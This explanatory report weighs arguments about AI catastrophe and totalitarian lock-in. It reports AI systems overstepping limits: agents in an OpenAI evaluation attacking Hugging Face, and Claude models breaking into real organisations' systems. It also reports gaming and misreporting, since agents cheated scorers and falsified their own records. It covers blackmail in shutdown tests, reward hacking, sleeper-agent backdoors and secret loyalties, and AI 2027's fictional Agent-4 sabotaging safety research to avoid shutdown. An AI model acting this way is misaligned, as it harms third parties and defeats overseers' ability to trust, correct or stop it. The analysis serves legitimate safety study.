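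When the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class, the model did not turn hostile, so the code alone can't explain the change. A natural reading is that secretly giving people dangerous code is what a malicious assistant would do, and the model learned to act like one in general. OpenAI researchers later found patterns inside such models that resembled a villainous persona, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse most of the change.

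The model wrote hostile text, most likely through imitation. The result shows that training a model on something narrow can make it worse in ways its developers never intended, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It doesn't show that the model had a stable wish to enslave anyone.

The same thing can happen when a developer carelessly rewards cheating in the kind of training companies really use. In another Anthropic study, from November 2025, a model learned to cheat at coding tasks from Claude's own training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

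### The charge that the tests are contrived

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a careful criticism of this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). The paper compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In one, the psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who seemed to form sentences in sign language. After studying video recordings, Terrace concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

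Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same weaknesses in AI research: researchers readily attribute human traits to other agents, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They don't deny that AI might one day scheme, but they want experiments with proper control conditions and less use of words like "pretend" or "want" where a plainer description would do.

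Some of this criticism applies to the blackmail study. An inbox that contains both a shutdown plan and evidence of an affair looks like a plot device, and Anthropic described the server-room test as extremely contrived. But the study did have control conditions, and there is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that models misbehave because they can tell the scenario isn't real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This evidence is suggestive at best, because what a model says about its situation may not be its true reason for acting.

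Anthropic has since tested for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated jobs. It found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail and easier to imagine in a real office, but they still occurred in simulations. The events of summer 2026 extended the argument beyond laboratory tests.

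### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a very large number of AI agents. It meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 used it, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days examining what the agents had done and written.

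METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to broken test questions. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for a way to cheat. They soon had the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, though they could have submitted their answers without doing so.

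The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. The classifier found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for generally useful passwords and equipment. Nobody reported finding agents that attacked Hugging Face in order to hurt it.

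The agents understood that they were going beyond their task. Some raised ethical doubts, but these seldom stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen access but decided against deleting or restarting the company's machines, and a fourth vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. In all the records, METR found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did so, and one reasoned that it wasn't its job.

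The agents treated each other quite differently. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some used up their remaining chances on experiments that might help the others. Several described this as altruistic. Since each agent's official task concerned only its own score, the agents were evidently able to act for someone else's benefit, but they rarely did so for the company they were attacking. They may have been imitating how human teams talk, but they also acted on what they said, which set back their own tasks.

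The July attack is better described as reckless than hostile, and many of the agents came close to indifference. They behaved like a person who knows that a break-in is wrong but goes ahead because colleagues are doing it. The few refusals are evidence against complete indifference, since they show that moral objections sometimes affected what an agent did.

METR acknowledges that the inquiry covered only one week, that the investigators relied on error-prone AI tools because the records were far too long for people to read, and that OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. The agents also put a great deal of work into falsifying their own records, but their written reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer rather than escaping human control. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,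 reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

### Claude's attacks on real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth case. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did because an outside contractor had set up the exercises wrongly.

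Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. All fifteen probably belonged to security firms that inspect new software, so the damage was small, but the model had no control over which systems installed the code.

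Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems in the incident were real. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. When the researchers paused the record early in the run and asked whether real people might be affected, up to 88% of the model's answers were yes. That share fell close to zero as the run went on. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers promised that its operators would not see the reply, compared with 13% without that promise.

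A second set of experiments changed the evidence and let the model continue from there. Stronger signs that the internet was real, shown when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, and it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. But when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, it never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

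That last result is the best evidence in these cases for distinguishing recklessness from indifference. An AI that gave no weight to harm would have ignored the message. Mythos 5's objection to attacking real people took effect only when there was no room for doubt, and the model was very good at finding reasons for doubt. Similarly, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

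The other models made different mistakes. An unnamed research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped as soon as it identified its mistake, but in most replays it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It copied user data and deleted records. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. SecurityWeek reports that in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated its victims as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and considered that they might be unrelated outsiders in only 1%.

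In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It also considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to hack anything and the safeguards that the testers had switched off would be running. But a faulty set-up doesn't explain every case. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 test runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

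Some lapses also happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw in a website, getting round a fee or access restriction, evading limits on one of its own tools, and sending a sensitive form it should not have sent. Fortune reported that in one case Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic says the known cases had very little effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The cases suggest carelessness about the people receiving the form or running the website, but no wish to hurt them.

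These incidents don't settle the dispute over contrived tests, but critics can no longer say that models do harm only in invented stories. The models were trying too hard to pass a test, not resisting shutdown or threatening anyone who stood in their way, as the most famous story had suggested they would. Anthropic admits that its checks before release didn't reveal misbehaviour this serious, because it had never combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real.

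Treating a scenario as a simulation also seems to affect behaviour differently depending on the task. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test, while Mythos 5 took the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to attack. This may be because a moral dilemma in a test suggests that somebody is judging the model's character, while a simulated hacking exercise suggests that there are no victims. If so, making tests more realistic would increase some kinds of misbehaviour and reduce others.

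### How far good behaviour carries over

Whether any of this matters for a superintelligence depends on how well training carries over to situations it didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens, the unit in the table, are words or parts of words.

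| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

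The conversations in the last row are quite unlike the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Surprisingly, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader check of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the reasons in the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

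Training directly on near-copies of the tests was less reliable. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found ways to improve other models' scores on tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and privacy violations, without making the models less capable. This is another reason for hope, because it could greatly speed up alignment work. But the scores come from public tests, and as Sonnet 4.5 showed, a score can improve more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

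In December 2026, after all these results, Jack Lindsey wrote an update for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice experiment is compatible with this, but it is an encouraging exception that developers can't yet count on repeating.

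People who expect catastrophe think these cases confirm their argument. If an AI's good behaviour doesn't carry over from chat to email, or last until the third step after a reminder, they see no reason to expect it to survive once the AI has a real chance to take over, which nobody can safely test. Human supervision may also get weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

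Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". He might trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human. He remains very worried about later systems, partly because people can still check most of what today's models do but may not be able to do so for later ones.

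More hopeful researchers point out that newer models behave better. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation. Investigators found the faults, and in some cases training reduced them. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of trial and error to make AI safe. So far it has worked after the harm was done, in cases where the harm was small.

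Poor generalisation also counts against the strongest form of the pessimists' case, because a model whose character changes from one context to the next may not have the single, lasting goal that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes to a superintelligence. Pessimists can reply that companies are training models to work on longer and longer tasks, which rewards persistence, and that OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent.

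None of the incidents involved an AI that wanted people dead or had a secret plan of its own. But the pessimists' argument doesn't depend on AI hating people. A far more capable system with Mythos 5's faults could do enormous damage while pursuing an assigned task. People stopped Mythos 5's software from spreading by removing it within an hour. The danger of the same recklessness in a stronger system depends on whether people could still do that.

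## AI and lasting global totalitarianism

An AI that reliably followed orders would be very useful to a ruler who wanted to keep power forever. Dictatorships are already common, so people who fear a permanent one have to explain why it would outlast earlier ones and why no free country would remain. Their case depends mainly on the no-correction and severity premises.

### Why dictatorships have ended

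The economist Bryan Caplan examines how totalitarian regimes have ended in *The Totalitarian Threat*, his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He uses the term for governments that try to change how people think and live, which demand more than ordinary authoritarian ones and tend not to last as long. By the estimates he cites, Nazi Germany killed about 25 million civilians, the Soviet Union about 20 million and Mao's China 65 million. The Nazis fell after twelve years because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

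Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, rather than because it didn't work. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when reform began. If the Soviet leadership had considered only hardliners in 1985, it wouldn't have chosen Mikhail Gorbachev.

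Foreign countries weakened totalitarian regimes even without invading, because senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from other countries and falls behind them, until they can overthrow it at little risk. A worldwide totalitarian state would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries.

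Caplan says less about soldiers and officials who change sides, although insiders bring down most dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. A coup often replaces one dictator with another, but the figures show that rulers have most reason to fear insiders. Coups also need people who will carry them out. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

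Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He lowered his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a one-in-five chance, because 25% of anything higher would exceed 5%. He admitted he was guessing, but stood by the 5% in a post for Econlib (2008). The technologies he had in mind were mostly brain scans, genetic screening and drugs or treatments that could give a leader docile subjects or a longer life.

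### How AI could remove the causes

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how a small group could use AI to take over a country without many people's cooperation, and identify three risk factors.

AI could provide a workforce that obeys whoever runs an institution. A general planning a coup today needs many officers to follow illegal orders. If AI systems fly the drones, run the supply lines and write the orders, and the general controls their instructions, the general doesn't have to persuade anyone to go along.

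Another is secret loyalty. A senior employee of an AI company could train a model to behave normally but serve that employee's interests when it mattered. The army, the police and the ministries might all buy the model, and it could pass the loyalty on to its successor if it helped train that model. Experiments make this plausible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a later exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could talk to the model but not inspect its inner workings or training data, so an army that rents a model without that access might fail too.

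The last factor is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. A few people with such a system could plan a coup while everybody who might stop them relied on weaker tools.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several bodies share access to the most capable systems. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to catastrophe, calls their account convincing but notes the lack of much empirical work on it. The experiments show that someone could hide a loyalty in a model, but are far from showing that the model would help that person take over a country.

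*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI could preserve its founders' goals almost perfectly. It would store copies of the AI systems that understood those goals in many places, and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. If the systems in charge seemed to be drifting from the goals, the institution could start up an original copy and ask what it would have decided. Human successors can't consult a dead ruler this way, which makes it easier for them to change course, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. The paper concludes that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it were strong enough to defeat any rebels or rivals. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would also have less reason to make concessions to them.

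Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, was less confident. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that it relied on Riedel's informal notes rather than a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided much of the detail. It makes a good case that AI could preserve a goal, but an institution would still have to work out how to pursue that goal through every new invention, plague or split among its own officials, and even a perfect copy of the founder's judgement could make a fatal mistake.

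### The arithmetic of permanence

If a regime has the same probability h of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving for n years is

(1 − h)^n

A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century and about two chances in a billion of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly chance of collapse falls to 0.01%, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Even odds of having collapsed after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
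|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Making a dictatorship much more stable is therefore not enough to make it permanent. Suppose the 2% yearly risk of collapse consists of 1% for coups, 0.5% for trouble over succession and 0.5% for everything else, including foreign wars. If AI eliminated coups and succession crises, the yearly risk would still be 0.5%, and the regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To last that long, it has to suppress every cause of collapse, including ones nobody has thought of.

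The constant rate is a simplification. A regime might grow more secure with age as it eliminates its opponents, or less secure as its machinery becomes harder to change. The rate is also unknown, which makes long survival more likely than a single best guess suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 2%, and a 10% chance that AI has reduced it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost all of it from the case in which the risk is tiny. Using the average yearly risk, about 1.8%, would give roughly one chance in 80 million. Someone can therefore take lock-in seriously without thinking that AI is likely to remove every threat to a ruler, as long as they think there is a reasonable chance of it.

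### Facial recognition and protest in China

Of the ways AI could support totalitarian rule, surveillance is the one researchers can already measure. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares unrest in Chinese prefectures from 2014 to 2020 (9,267 incidents, according to MIT News) with almost three million government contracts. More than 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies, mostly police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after quarters with more unrest than usual.

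It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places that have a lot of it may also have a lot of protests, even if it prevents some. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but can't be chosen by the police. They worked out which local weather conditions made unrest more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

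An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a measure based on how much prefectures typically differ, reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the AI had no measurable effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no measurable effect either, so the result probably isn't due to some places being richer or better run. The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, in the basic analysis, though it passes the usual 5% test once the researchers allow for differences in population.

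The study also found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. The change is modest, but it is in the direction Davidson and colleagues fear, towards a force with fewer people who could refuse an order. The contracts also helped the industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, many of them for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

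*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches similar conclusions with different data. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-level photographs and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and may have moved some of it a few streets away. The paper suggests that facial recognition works because it lets police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd forms. The city-level result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the weather-based result.

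Yet protest in China rose by 48% in the first eleven months of 2025 compared with the same period of 2024, according to an analysis for Sky News cited by Tibetan Review. The numbers come from a project by the American organisation Freedom House that searches Chinese social media for posts about protests before censors delete them. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests between April and June. That is fewer than in an average quarter of 2025, but protest may not be declining, because protests over unpaid wages peak before the Lunar New Year. The count is also incomplete. When Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds had disappeared.

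*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues from this trend that surveillance has not given China's rulers the control some people feared. It notes that algorithms can hide a complaint about stolen land or unpaid wages but can't settle it, and that surveillance may reduce trust in the government. In 2022, protests against lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship and ended with direct criticism of the national leadership.

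These findings are consistent with the studies of facial recognition, since the technology may prevent some protests while a slowing economy causes many more. But even if it worked perfectly against crowds, it might not make a dictatorship last much longer. Caplan makes this point about surveillance in general. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they reached the top. An AI that read every official's messages might find such sceptics, which street cameras can't do, but none of these studies tests that.

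Carrozza and colleagues think surveillance AI makes the most difference in countries that are only now becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building a network of informers and neighbourhood committees, but a government without one can now buy much of the same capacity ready-made. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a study in March found that eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, with Nigeria responsible for over $470 million of it. Democracies also buy it, including India, where police scanned the crowds at recent youth protests from vans with facial-recognition cameras. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reports that activists have challenged them in court. If such systems spread, more countries may become dictatorships, but that alone would not create a single worldwide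 dictatorship.

### Bad information, rival states and armed opponents

Dictators often make terrible decisions because people are afraid to bring them bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI has no family to protect and could read the original reports, so it might tell a ruler the truth. But its makers will probably be afraid of the ruler, and may train it to flatter. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could make autocrats' information worse, because it learns from societies in which people hide what they think. Sharma and colleagues also found that chatbot users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement, and a dictator would probably do the same.

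This is a good reason to expect dictators to keep making mistakes, but mistakes don't always bring them down. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved some 30 million people to death, and he stayed in power until he died. Bad information is most dangerous to a regime with enemies strong enough to exploit it, and a worldwide regime would have no such enemies.

The ruler would also have to trust the machines, and couldn't rely on AI guards that explained away inconvenient evidence, as Claude Mythos 5 did. If alignment remains as unreliable as it is now, replacing an army with AI would be risky for the ruler. But this is a much stronger objection to the permanence of an AI dictatorship than to its beginning, because a coup might need the systems to behave for only a few days, while permanent rule would need them to behave for centuries.

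Rival states are the main obstacle to a worldwide dictatorship. When Caplan was writing his chapter, Bostrom suggested to him that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Whether he is right depends on how fast AI improves. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, where each generation of AI took half as long as the last, a country six months behind would have only the third generation when the leader had finished all the later ones. If each generation instead took 10% longer than the last, a six-month lead would never amount to one generation.

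A country with better AI would also not necessarily defeat its rivals. A country that fell behind could still have nuclear missiles on submarines, and the leading country would have to find and disable almost all of them or persuade their owners to surrender. Several rival dictatorships might also coexist indefinitely, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan thinks this would be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarianism, since officials would have no free country to compare their own with. It would still be less stable than a single world state, because any of the rivals might liberalise.

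AI can also help a ruler's opponents. Caplan recalls that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise, contrary to what Orwell expected of technology. The Human Rights Foundation is trying to give human rights defenders AI agents that run privately on their own equipment, which they could use to translate testimony or search leaked documents. Such tools work best while the government still depends on people who might be persuaded. Translation and research are little help against an army of drones, and opponents would need comparable weapons or allies inside the system that controls the drones.

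### Would stopping AI require a police state?

Some critics think the people who warn about AI are more likely to bring about tyranny than AI is. The best-known is Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook and a co-founder of the surveillance and data company Palantir. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it. He argued that people frightened of AI, nuclear war or climate change would accept a world government with the power to halt science. In lectures that autumn, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the sort of people he meant, according to newspapers that obtained recordings.

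Caplan had already made the charge without the theology, warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He quoted the writer Robert Wright as an example of what he called "best-case thinking". Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, by letting international inspectors search them for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan answered that a world government with the power to search freezers might not stop there. But he accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really was doomed without decisive action.

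Douthat pointed out that an Antichrist might well use the tools that Thiel's companies build. Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing. Douthat's point reveals a weakness in Thiel's position, because a totalitarian government can acquire surveillance technology without help from people who fear AI. But it doesn't refute Thiel's claim that fear makes people more willing to accept such a government.

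Bostrom gave the critics their best evidence in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but someone may one day draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used it, and no government could have caught them all in time. Surviving such an invention might require extremely effective policing everywhere and a way to make every country take part.

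Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI looks for signs of forbidden activity. He doesn't recommend building it, and he recognises that such a system could make a tyranny permanent. But his argument implies that if a technology were dangerous enough and easy enough to build, people would have to choose between mass surveillance and disaster. The dispute about AI is therefore partly about whether anyone could build superintelligence, or whether it would be more like a nuclear bomb, which takes rare materials and a large factory.

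In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty requiring all powerful AI chips to be kept where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest setting the limit for unsupervised chips very low, at eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI. If a country broke the rules and ignored every warning, the others would have to be willing to destroy its data centres by force. In November 2025, researchers at their institute published a more detailed draft agreement with a limit equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

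Other proposals don't specify how they would be enforced. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement was a few lines long and didn't specify who would check compliance.

Supporters of a treaty reply to Thiel that it could be enforced by monitoring chips rather than people. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. One company in Taiwan makes most of these chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory to the data centre without reading anyone's messages. International inspectors already visit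 nuclear plants and chemical factories, and the countries that admit them haven't become police states as a result. These arrangements don't require a world government either. Caplan's figure of 25% applied to a world with only one country, whereas a treaty leaves its members independent and able to withdraw.

That reply is convincing about large data centres, but it gets weaker as the limit gets lower. Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so satellites would not spot them. Inspectors would have to account for chips that companies had already sold, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to hide them. Methods also improve. If they cut the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 15 in eight years.

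This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware. The critics' argument is strongest here, because a ban on publishing certain ideas restricts people rather than chips. Governments would have to decide which papers on mathematics or programming were illegal, and some would use that power against research they disliked for other reasons. The United States has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s and remained a democracy. But far more people do useful work on the methods behind AI than ever did on bombs, so the ban would affect many more people.

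The more immediate danger of a treaty may be war. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, and no one stopped it. If countries believed a single hidden data centre could kill everyone, they would find it much harder to tolerate a country that refused inspections. Bombing the data centre could start the kind of war the treaty's supporters also want to avoid. A false report could also lead to war. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons it turned out not to have.

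How much risk of war or tyranny to accept for a treaty depends on what would happen without one. Someone who agrees with Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should accept a considerable risk to prevent it, but someone who puts the danger at 1% shouldn't. People who put it at 10% or 20% have reason to want strict controls on large data centres, which restrict freedom only a little, but should be much more reluctant to ban research or fight a war.

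How much a ban would help a would-be dictator also depends on whom it covers. A treaty that stopped private companies but let a few governments continue in secret would give those governments the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If the treaty also covered armies and intelligence agencies, it would keep the most capable AI out of a dictator's hands. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that applies to everyone, including the governments that enforce it.

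## The AI 2027 scenario: from a race to extinction

How much people should sacrifice for a treaty depends on what would happen without one. The most widely read account of that is *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

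Kokotajlo had already published a rougher scenario in August 2021, which correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

### From automated coding to extinction

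OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, because a company that automates its own research can pull ahead of its competitors. AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, the company finds in one month the improvements in training methods that would have taken it three months without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
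| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. China's leading company then stays about two months behind, and both governments become afraid to slow down.

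Meanwhile Agent-4 has acquired the wrong goals. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Its trainers can reward honesty only where they can check the answer, and elsewhere they reward whatever looks honest. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people about as much as people care about insects. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself, so it deliberately does poor work on any safety research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some of this research. Detectors for deceptive thoughts also raise alarms, but they have raised false ones before. In October somebody leaks a memo about these warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using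 Agent-4.

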